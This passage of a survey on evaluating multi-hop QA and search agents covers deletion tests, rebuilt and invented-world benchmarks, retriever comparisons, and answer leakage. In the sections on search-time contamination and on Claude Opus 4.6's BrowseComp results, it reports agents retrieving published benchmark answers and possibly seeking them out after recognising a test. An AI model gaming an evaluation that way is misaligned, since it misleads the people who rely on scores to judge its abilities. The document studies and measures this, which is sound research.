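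BNR = (1/N) · Σ bᵢ/nᵢ

Here is an invented set of five questions.

| Question | Hops | Correct with all evidence | Deletions that break the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | 2 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | Yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | Yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| E | 2 | No | not counted | – |

The BNR is 1.75 divided by 4, or about 44%. Pooling the ten deletions would give 40%, because question C would then count twice as much as the others. The calculation leaves out question E because a model that fails with all the evidence will usually fail without some of it too, so those failures don't show whether the model depends on the deleted evidence.

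Deleting any text might hurt a model's performance, so Tao and colleagues also ran a control that removes about the same amount of background text. They applied both deletions to five existing benchmarks. Two of these were adversarial sets that add false chains to existing questions: FalseCoTQA, built on MuSiQue, and Bhuiya and colleagues' distractors, built on HotpotQA. The figures are averages over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

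| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, background deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

Deleting background text, the control condition, barely changes scores on the three standard benchmarks, as expected. Deleting evidence lowers them, but far less than it would if models needed every hop.

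Shortcuts of the Corliss Archer kind can't explain BNRs this low. A reader who skips straight to the last hop still needs the passage that contains the answer, so deleting a supporting passage should break a two-hop question half the time, a three-hop question a third of the time and a four-hop question a quarter of the time. The MuSiQue sample has 430, 244 and 116 questions of these lengths, so such a reader would have a BNR of about 41%. The models' BNR was 27.4%, so they must often have answered correctly without the passage that states the answer. On HotpotQA, even if every failure came from deleting the sentences with the answer, the models would still have answered correctly after two in three of those deletions.

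Models that answer correctly after evidence is removed are probably drawing on memory or the remaining text. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Tao and colleagues deleted only the marked sentences of one article and left the rest of it in the prompt. Guessing also helps, particularly on comparison questions. If a question compares two people's ages, a model missing one birth date can still pick the right person half the time.

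Models can also answer questions by combining partial evidence with partial knowledge. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a model to classify whether a prompt contains enough information to answer its question. The model's classifications matched human labels 93% of the time on a small test set. It classified 55.4% of the paper's MuSiQue sample as insufficient, although MuSiQue supplies its own gold paragraphs. Across three datasets, strong models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of the insufficient cases correctly, and many correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues excluded the questions that a model could answer with no text.

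When a test removes every document, the score depends partly on the model's willingness to guess, so the test is less decisive than it looks. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, ran this test on five small open models with two-hop MuSiQue questions, and none got more than 1.8% right. Most of them answered "Unanswerable". This shows that the models weren't answering from memory in that set-up, but they may still have remembered some of the answers.

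### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then built REALHOP, a set of new questions meant to require every hop. Their example is a question about the museum that displays a manuscript written by Alan Reed's son.

1. *Rename.* Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. The relations stay the same, but nobody can have read the answer before.
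2. *Split relations.* For at least half of the hops, always including the last, two facts replace one. An exhibition catalogue lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7, and entry E7 names Harbor Museum as the venue. Neither fact places the manuscript on its own.
3. *Add complete competing paths.* Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A reader who looks for any manuscript in any museum now finds two, and has to check who is the son. Each hop gets at least one complete competitor.
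4. *Place the sentences.* The new facts go into existing passages, whose original text stays in its original order as background.
5. *Check and freeze.* Programs and models look for missing facts, unclear references and accidental second answers. Only then do the deletion runs begin.

Without the freeze, the team could have kept only the questions that models failed after a deletion, which would have guaranteed a high BNR. Two annotators also read 100 finished questions, with a third settling disagreements, and accepted 98. The two rejected questions each had a pronoun that referred to the wrong person.

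Rebuilding 790 MuSiQue questions raised their average BNR from 27.4% to 94.4%. With all the evidence present, the three models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. When a hop's passage was removed, they kept only about 6% of their correct answers, compared with 90–93% when the same amount of background text was removed. About two-thirds of the wrong answers to rebuilt questions were the exact end point of a competing path, so these paths do mislead models.

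Tao and colleagues added the ingredients separately on 73 of the questions.

| Version | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, three current models | Accuracy, six earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% | 65.5% |
| Renamed, with split relations | 93.0% | 57.9% | 58.8% |
| Plus looser competing paths | 89.8% | 85.2% | 34.2% |
| Plus strict competing paths | 87.9% | 86.8% | 25.3% |
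| Plus both kinds | 82.8% | 91.3% | 19.5% |

A strict path goes wrong at exactly the hop it tests, while a looser one may go wrong at a later hop. Renaming and splitting more than double the BNR and lower current models' accuracy by only two points. The experiment doesn't separate the two changes, but renaming probably accounts for much of the gain, because it prevents models from getting the answer from memory or the untouched background text. The competing paths then add about thirty points, mostly because they lead models that skip a hop to wrong answers.

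Between the original questions and the full construction, accuracy fell 46 points for GPT-4o and five other earlier models, but 12 points for current ones. The original MuSiQue was a poor test of whether current models can follow a chain of reasoning, since they could pass it without doing so. But they still got about five in six of the rebuilt questions right, even though those questions left few other ways to reach the answer. The low BNR is therefore much stronger evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than of a weakness in the models.

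### FRAMES and long documents

FRAMES, the set of questions that span several Wikipedia articles, does not mark the hops, so Tao and colleagues had a model propose a chain for 81 of its questions and quote the evidence for each step. The original questions had a BNR of only 6.6–8.1%, and the rebuilt ones reached 88.9–89.9%. The original figure is low partly because the test deletes only a quoted span from an article that can run to 24,000 characters, where a well-known fact may easily appear more than once. The rebuilt questions also have only names as answers and avoid numbers, which removes much of what made FRAMES a test of composition.

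The long-document version has 216 questions, with prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. It keeps only the task styles of LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark on long texts, and each question asks about an invented chain scattered through the document. Its BNR was 96.5–98.1% on three models.

Rebuilding the questions had a large effect on the ranking. On the original multiple-choice questions, 16 models scored between 58.3% and 72.2%, a spread of 13.9 points. On the rebuilt questions in the same format, the spread was 59.2 points. In the main version, where models write a short answer and each score averages three runs, several models changed places in the ranking.

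| Model | Original score | Original rank | Rebuilt score | Rebuilt rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 2 | 82.6% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 3 | 64.5% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 6 | 54.5% | 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.7% | 5 | 27.2% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2% | 1 | 29.5% | 12 |

The model that ranked first in the original table came twelfth on the rebuilt questions. It's less clear which skill separates the models, because the evidence is spread through a very long prompt, and a low score may mean that a model overlooked a sentence, confused a son with a nephew, or failed to join the facts. A BNR near 97% doesn't explain the low scores, since it only counts questions that the model got right.

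In another test in the same paper, removing a random continuous fifth of the document lowered three models' scores by 1.4–2.3 points on the original questions and 11.4–23.8 points on the rebuilt ones. If each original question depended on a single passage, a random cut would remove that passage one time in five, and about 51% of correct answers would survive three separate cuts. In a sample of 100 LongBench v2 questions, 75–82% of correct answers survived, so many of the questions can evidently be answered from more than one part of the document.

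### Needing a fact and using it

A high BNR shows that the model lost correct answers when the evidence was removed. It doesn't show how the model used the evidence, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. On the museum question, one model may work out the family tree, identify the author and follow his manuscript to the museum. Another may spot the word "son" next to a title and look for that title elsewhere. Both need every sentence and would have a high BNR, but only the first does what most people would call reasoning.

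BNR also depends on whether a model guesses when it lacks information. Suppose two models read the full text equally well, but after a deletion one says it can't tell and the other guesses. The cautious model gets the higher BNR, because saying it can't tell counts as a lost answer. BNR therefore reflects both dependence on evidence and readiness to guess, so it is safer to use it to describe a benchmark than to rank models.

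The competing paths complicate the figure further. After a deletion, a false path may remain intact and lead the model to a wrong answer, which raises the BNR. This seems fair, since the false path also prevents a lucky guess. But when Tao and colleagues delete a MuSiQue passage, they remove any competing facts in it too, so the model doesn't face the same false paths after each deletion. *CRiT-QA* (2026), which addresses the same problem, also uses invented entities and false chains, and finds that model scores drop sharply. Without deletion runs, such a drop mostly shows that the questions are hard.

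It is also unclear whether anyone needs to answer questions like these. Outside a benchmark, important facts tend to appear in several places, and it is legitimate for a reader to use a second source or rely on what they already know. Questions designed so that each fact appears once, under a name nobody has heard of, remove both advantages, along with the chance to use general knowledge to notice that an answer is implausible.

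The rebuilt questions are closer to work on private documents. A company's contracts contain names that no model saw in training and many details that are easy to confuse, such as two subsidiaries with similar names or a clause that one amendment changed and another didn't. Testing whether a model can tell a son from a nephew therefore suits that work. For finding public facts on the web, a low BNR on HotpotQA may reflect realistic conditions better than a high one on REALHOP.

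### Deleting documents from a search

All of these tests put the text in the prompt, so they don't measure search skill. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) recorded an agent running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it searched Wikipedia to answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions. For each document the agent had read, they returned to that point in the run, removed the document from the results and let the agent continue. They scored whether the final answer got worse, whether the next query found less gold evidence and whether the agent needed more turns.

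To answer one question, an agent must find the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. One page names Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party, so a reader who has only that page can't answer. The agent still needs the page to get the name for its next query. Similarly, in 35.7% of 23,322 document readings, the document didn't improve the answer of a reader who saw it alone, but deleting it hurt the agent's run on balance.

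This is direct evidence that some multi-hop searches go through an intermediate step, but it is weaker than the 35.7% suggests. A document counts if removing it makes the agent take one extra turn, even when the final answer stays correct, and removing the median document had no effect. Any change to a list of results can also lead a language model to write a different query. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues kept only questions whose gold articles all appeared in the top 50 results for the original question, which leaves out the cases where finding the bridge matters most.

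Deleting a fact from a large collection is harder than deleting it from a prompt, because another page may repeat it. *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of how search agents weigh evidence, removes answers from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. It searches with the question, with the article's title plus the answer, and with the key passage itself, then hides the related passages that give the answer away. It repeats this until a round finds no more leaks, for at most four rounds, and discards any question it can't clear. An experimenter who deleted only the key passage could easily conclude that a model didn't need the fact, when the model had found another copy of it.

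## Answers remembered or found online

If a model still answers correctly after researchers delete the evidence for a hop, they can't tell from that result where it got the answer. The model may have learned it in training or, if it can search the live web, opened a page that prints the benchmark's question next to its answer. In either case, it could answer without working through the hops.

### What a closed-book score subtracts

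The gain from searching is a model's score with tools minus its closed-book score, which it gets without documents or tools. This subtraction matters even on benchmarks whose makers tried to exclude remembered answers. MuSiQue's filters dropped opening questions that models of around 2020 could answer without text, but *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites an F1 of over 26% for a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, given no paragraphs.

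*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports BrowseComp scores with and without search tools for six recent models, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools and gained 28.5 points from searching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points. Their totals, 73.0% and 69.8%, are close, but search contributed far more to DeepSeek's.

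Allowing four attempts raises a closed-book score. If every question had the same chance of being answered correctly on each attempt, a 13.7% success rate per attempt would be enough to solve 44.5% of them in four attempts. If the model got the same questions right every time, it would also score 44.5% on a single attempt. MiniMax's average for one attempt lies between these figures. The difference in counting may partly explain why the scores are so far above the 4.58% that *CORE* reports for another agent on BrowseComp-Plus.

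A closed-book baseline also goes out of date. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen models the same film and sports questions, written in March 2024, without giving them any documents. On the film questions, accuracy was 24.4% for a model whose training data ended in June 2023, 34.3% for one that ended in October 2023, and 43.9% for one that ended in mid-2024. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, accuracy rose from 3.8% for the oldest model to 27.4% for the newest. The newest model may be better in general, but it has fewer than half as many parameters as the oldest, so much of the gain probably comes from newer training data. Anyone who reuses an old baseline for a new model will therefore count some answers the model remembers as gains from search.

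### Knowing both facts

A correct closed-book answer can still involve composition. A model might recall that Hefferline taught at Columbia and that Columbia is in New York City, then combine the two facts. In that case, subtracting the closed-book score removes credit for composition as well as recall.

Models often fail to combine facts this way. In 2022, Press and colleagues documented a "compositionality gap" in the GPT-3 family, using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples where a model answers each hop correctly on its own but gets the combined question wrong, and reports the same failure in newer models. Suppose a model knows both facts for 60 of 100 questions and answers 36 of those 60 correctly. The gap is 24%, and the model's success rate on questions whose facts it knows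 is 60%.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models work through two-step prompts internally. Given "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model that does this would first identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. On average, the study found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second.

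Shortcuts can make a model look better at multi-hop reasoning than it is. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could say "United States" just because texts about her often mention it. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts. For their own dataset, SOCRATES, they kept a query only if its starting name and its answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents, which they used as a proxy for undisclosed training data. They also excluded queries whose answers a model could guess without the starting name.

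They then tested 41 models on the 7,232 remaining queries, without letting them write out the intermediate answer. The best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Models that wrote out their steps did much better, and their results varied far less with the type of intermediate answer.

The gap therefore applies more to models that answer immediately than to search agents, which normally write out their steps. A closed-book baseline should still give the model as much room to reason as the agent has. Requiring an immediate answer understates what the model can work out from memory, so subtracting the baseline score from the agent's overstates how much search contributes.

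### Memory that guides the search

Memory can help a model even when its closed-book score is near zero. For the question about the 1960s novel by a trained vet, an agent with no idea of the title might have to read 10,000 pages. A model that remembers 20 likely novels, without knowing which one fits, will usually fail the closed-book run but needs to read only about 40 pages. Subtracting the closed-book score then attributes all of the model's success to search.

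*LiveBrowseComp* tests how much agents depend on finding support for what they already believe. The experiment removed every document marked as evidence or as containing the answer from the frozen BrowseComp-Plus collection, then let agents search what remained. The results below are for four of the six models, along with the average for all six, and again count a question as correct if any of four attempts was correct.

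| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to agents that guess from memory and search mainly for confirmation. But an agent may be right to drop a guess when it finds no support for it. Many of the remaining documents were also distractors that could mislead even a careful reader.

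On either explanation, the closed-book score can badly overstate *g*, an agent's accuracy on questions whose evidence it didn't find. The run with the evidence removed is closer to that situation, and its average is about a quarter of the closed-book average. Evidently, after a failed search, models don't give many of the answers they can recall without tools.

The same paper traces where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, and the share passed 60% later in the run. This is consistent with agents relying on memory, but the measure also counts inferences from retrieved pages. If an agent reads two pages and infers a name that neither contains, a query using that name also counts as coming from the model's own reasoning.

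### Invented worlds

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new population of fictional people for each test, so a model can't have memorized facts about them. Its program creates family trees and random friendships, gives each person a birth date, a job and a hobby, and writes a short article about each from fixed templates. It then nests phrases to make questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", and a logic program works out every correct answer. The articles list only immediate relatives, so finding a nephew means finding a sibling and then the sibling's son.

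An experimenter can make the reasoning harder by lengthening the chains, or make the retrieval harder by adding people. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in worlds of three sizes.

| People in the world | All articles in the prompt | One search before answering | Agent that searches repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | Too long to fit | 7.0 | 36.9 |

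The scores are F1, and the prompts in the first two columns included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The agent's score fell by less than two points when the world was made a hundred times larger, so finding articles was not its main difficulty. It did nearly perfectly on easy questions in the smallest world and lost most of its points on long chains. A single search did badly at every size because the question doesn't name the people whose articles are needed. The models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the same design would still separate difficulty finding articles from difficulty with long chains.

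Generating a new fictional world for each test should rule out remembered and leaked answers, as long as nobody publishes that particular world. Gong and colleagues base this argument on the enormous number of possible worlds and leave testing it experimentally to later work. A model can still guess some answers, such as the number of brothers a person has. The generated articles also use sentences like "The job of David is a farmer", which makes them much easier to parse than ordinary documents.

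A low score in an invented world could mean that the chain was too hard, or that the model lacked the background knowledge it usually relies on. To separate these explanations, Gu and colleagues build each world twice. They sample connected facts from Wikidata and rename the people and places consistently, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model writes documents about the invented world, and a program then puts the real names back. The two sets of documents have the same sentences, links and chains of facts, and differ only in names and dates.

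Let *P*ᴿ be a system's score in the real-name world and *P*ˢ its score in the invented one. The knowledge advantage gap is

KA = *P*ᴿ − *P*ˢ

Each world has more than 6,000 documents and 1,200 multi-hop questions. Without documents, models scored an F1 of about 20 on the real-name questions and almost zero on the invented ones. This is how that gap changed as two of the models received more help.

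| What the model gets | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Gap of about 20 | Gap of about 20 |
| One search | 4.0 points wider | 1.3 points wider |
| Searching and reasoning in turn | 5.2 points narrower | 10.3 points narrower |

Real names must also have helped on questions that the models couldn't answer from memory alone, and a closed-book run doesn't detect this partial help. If memory only supplied whole answers, giving both systems a good search tool should shrink the gap, because search could supply those answers too. However, one search tool widened the gap.

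Gu and colleagues also put ten documents in the prompt, all the gold documents plus some distractors. The gap closed, and some models did slightly better in the invented world, perhaps because remembered facts no longer interfered. For these questions, memory helped mainly with finding the documents and hardly at all with combining them.

Part of the advantage comes from the search engine, which used a language model to index the documents and found fewer of the right ones in the invented world. An agent using a plain word-matching search engine might therefore show a smaller gap.

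In another of their tasks, which has no retriever, an agent has to get from one article to another by clicking links. GPT-5-mini's success rate was about 30 points higher with real names. Letting it read the pages as well as the links narrowed the gap by 9.3 points. When it saw only the links, it mentioned a name it hadn't yet encountered in 48% of its steps. In one run, an agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area chose Ghent because it knew that Ghent is in Belgium, which it hadn't learned from any page.

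The gap measures the net effect of knowing about particular people and places, including any harm from wrong or distracting memories. It doesn't capture general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals employ doctors, because that is equally useful in both worlds. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) report in *PhantomEnvironments* that training agents on real Wikipedia questions preserved or widened the gap, while training them in fictional worlds closed it.

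### Answers on the live web

Benchmark makers publish their questions so that others can check the results. Copies spread to dataset sites and code repositories, and papers and blog posts quote examples with their answers. Someone with access to a restricted dataset can upload a copy without the restriction. An agent that pastes part of a question into a search engine may find one of these copies more easily than the evidence, because the copy contains the question's wording.

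*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three Perplexity search agents, while answering a benchmark's questions, retrieved a copy of that benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, this happened for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 2–4% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In one log, an agent found the published answer and discarded its own calculation.

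Questions with leaked answers might have been easier anyway, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. If 3.4% of questions are affected, accuracy on the whole benchmark falls by about half a point. That effect is small, but it covers only one site and depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

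Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at more than one site and separated three kinds of leak: search results that include an address connected to the benchmark, pages that contain the question's wording or its source passage without the answer, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums copy widely. The agent opened a page with the question and answer for 24% of questions on MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and for less than 1% on MedXpertQA, a newer set.

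Only pages with answers clearly helped the agent. On MedMCQA, it got 97.5% of questions right when it found a page with the answer and didn't also find the question without its answer elsewhere. But it did worse on questions whose search results included any benchmark address (86.1%) than on the rest (90.2%). Counting suspicious addresses is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a score is inflated.

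The paper's headline figure, an inflation of up to 4%, has this weakness. It comes from 149 biomedical questions in Humanity's Last Exam and appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on the 77 that brought up no benchmark address (20.8%). The agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149, so leaked answers could have raised its score by at most two points.

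In the same study, frequent leaks did not always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The score had almost no room to rise, and the 97% may itself partly reflect remembered questions, since MedQA is an old public exam set. A search tool called Valyu leaked no answers on MedQA, probably because it draws on curated medical sources, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical research articles. Some of those cases are hard to call cheating, because a legitimate search would also open the article behind a research question.

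### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Some BrowseComp answers have also leaked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported that a group of agents running on the model answered 86.81% of the 1,266 questions correctly. On 6 March 2026, the card's changelog reported that a better detection program had flagged 11 "unintended solutions". Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell to 86.57%.

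The changelog doesn't distinguish answers the model came across while searching from any it sought out after recognising the test. But it links to a post on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, so a leaked page is probably not the whole explanation. The difference matters for interpreting the score because blocking a page stops an agent from stumbling on it, but an agent that recognises the benchmark may look for the answers elsewhere.

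For the best single agent, Anthropic counted three flagged answers as wrong without running the questions again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had treated the group's 11 answers the same way, the group would have scored 85.94%. The choice of rule changes the group's score by about 0.6 points, more than twice the 0.24 points that Anthropic took off that score. The better rule depends on the purpose, since a fresh run estimates what the agent can do without the leak, while marking the answer wrong penalises the original run.

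Neither correction accounts for any facts the model memorized in training, which even a perfect filter on the search tool wouldn't remove. Anthropic trained the model on public web data up to May 2025, and BrowseComp came out in April 2025.

### Blocking, freezing and replacing questions

Blocking sites prevents leaks only from those sites. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of addresses in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Another model then read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and people checked the ones it flagged. A later version of the process found three cases the original had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Reading transcripts can find leaks on sites that nobody thought to block, but only if the transcripts include what the agent saw. Most commercial agents show outsiders only a summary and a list of sources.

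Another option is to restrict the search to pages published before the benchmark. When Han and colleagues did this, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, though the restriction may also have removed useful pages unrelated to the benchmark. Date filters are also unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) audited two search engines with forecasting questions, whose answers should not exist before the cut-off date. At least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

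A frozen corpus, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, excludes pages published after it was collected, so agents can't find leaked answers in it unless it already contains a copy of the benchmark. It also lets researchers compare agents on the same documents. But models can still answer some questions from memory, and those in the table above averaged 26.1% on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with no documents.

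New questions address both problems temporarily. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before its construction. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, 11 models averaged 28.0% to 43.2%, 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so the answers to the newer questions don't seem much harder to find.

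The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 scored lowest of the 11 on BrowseComp, at 51.4%, but its 37.6% on the new questions put it ahead of GLM 5.1, which fell from 68.0% to 33.9%. The rank correlation between the two sets was still 0.74, so rankings on BrowseComp predicted rankings on the new questions fairly well.

If recalling full answers explained the drops, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have lost the most. MiniMax M2.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM 5.1 closed-book but lost slightly less, 32.4 points against 34.1. Partial recall could explain this, and so could differences in how well the agents handle recent pages. Zhang, Dev and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Test of Time*. They found that whether scores drop on material newer than a model's training data depends heavily on how the questions are written, even when the source material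 is the same.

Memory can still help on these questions despite a closed-book score below 2%. One question starts with a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and ends with the year of an older flaw in an email marketing tool. A model has to search at least once to identify the 2026 flaw, but it may then be able to recall the older flaw and complete the remaining hops from what it learned in training.

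Fresh questions also lose their freshness over time. *LiveBrowseComp* can be downloaded from Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found the leaked copies of other benchmarks.

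## Swapping the retriever or supplying the evidence

Even after researchers rule out remembered and leaked answers, the rest of an agent's score could come from the search engine or from how the model uses it. To separate the two, researchers can keep the questions and documents fixed and change only the retriever or only the model. They can also skip the search and put the gold evidence in the prompt, which is called a supplied-evidence test.

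In the formula A = r·c + (1 − r)·g, a better retriever mainly raises *r*, the share of questions on which the agent finds the evidence. Supplying the evidence sets *r* to 1, so the score becomes an estimate of the conversion rate *c*.

### A fixed set of documents

On the live web, pages change and search companies don't disclose how they rank them, so the same agent may get different results on two runs. Nobody has a list of the pages that support each answer, either. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus in August 2025 to provide a fixed collection of documents and, for each question, a set of supporting documents.

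The original BrowseComp contains only questions and answers. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to search the web for supporting pages. The model split the question into clues and listed a page and a passage for each one. For example, one question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors. One was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. The supporting pages are the paper's abstract, one author's staff page and another's research profile.

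Of the 1,266 original questions, o3 gave no usable evidence for 124, and another 137 relied on a page that the team couldn't download. Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If the documents fell short, they looked for better ones for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed. When the students checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time.

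To collect distractors, the team had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler searches, then downloaded up to 100 Google results per search. The full collection has 100,195 documents, which average 5,179 words.

BrowseComp-Plus leaves out about a third of the original BrowseComp questions. Some of these were probably harder than average, since neither a strong model nor a persistent student could document the answer, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't interchangeable. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added educational web pages until it held 9.8 million documents, about 98 times as many by their own counts, though their text gives the increase as roughly tenfold. The ranking of the retrievers didn't change, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank, from about seven points to under two for the open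 model Qwen3-32B. They ran agents on the larger collection with only two models, neither of which scored above 11% on either version, so the test is weak evidence of how strong agents would cope with a web-sized collection.

### Two retrievers and seven models

The team's simplest retriever, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever converts the query and each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. This method can match "vet" with "animal doctor", which BM25 can't. The strongest dense retriever in the study was Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

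With the full question as the query, BM25's first five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the dense retriever's contained 14.5%. In the first 1,000 results, those shares rose to 13.7% for BM25 and 76.7% for the dense retriever. Chen and colleagues then gave each retriever to several models as a search tool. Evidence recall in this table is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent's searches returned, averaged over all questions.

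| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Evidence recall, BM25 | Evidence recall, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

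Every model scored higher with the dense retriever. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B each gained about 14 points, while GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 more than doubled their scores. Most of the commercial models also made slightly fewer searches.

Changing the model mattered more than changing the retriever. With the dense retriever, the best and worst models were 60 points apart, and GPT-5 with BM25 beat GPT-4.1 with the dense retriever by 20 points. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and saw at most 116 results, yet it found 61.7% of the evidence. A single search using the question itself would have found 13.7% in its top 1,000 results. Most of the evidence GPT-5 found with BM25 therefore depended on how it worded its queries.

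The retriever can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.5 points ahead of GPT-4.1 with BM25 and 6.7 points behind it with the dense retriever. A leaderboard that uses one search tool therefore ranks combinations of model and tool, and the order may change with a different search engine. In the 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues add that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, between its scores with the two retrievers, although Google searched the open web instead of the frozen collection.

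### Handing over the evidence

GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when its prompt contained all the evidence documents. Human reviewers confirmed that the documents did answer the questions it missed. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%, but in 50 of its failures the documents were too long for the model. Without those 50 questions, it would have scored about 89%. The two models were 25 points apart when they had to search and 10 points apart when given the evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of open models was combining reasoning with the use of a search tool.

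GPT-4.1's scores form a ladder:

| What GPT-4.1 had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.6% |
| Dense retriever | 35.4% |
| Dense retriever and a tool that opens whole documents | 43.6% |
| All the evidence in the prompt | 93.5% |

The document-opening tool helped because the search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, every document that contains the answer has it only after that point. The last step adds 50 points, but poor retrieval alone may not explain the whole gain.

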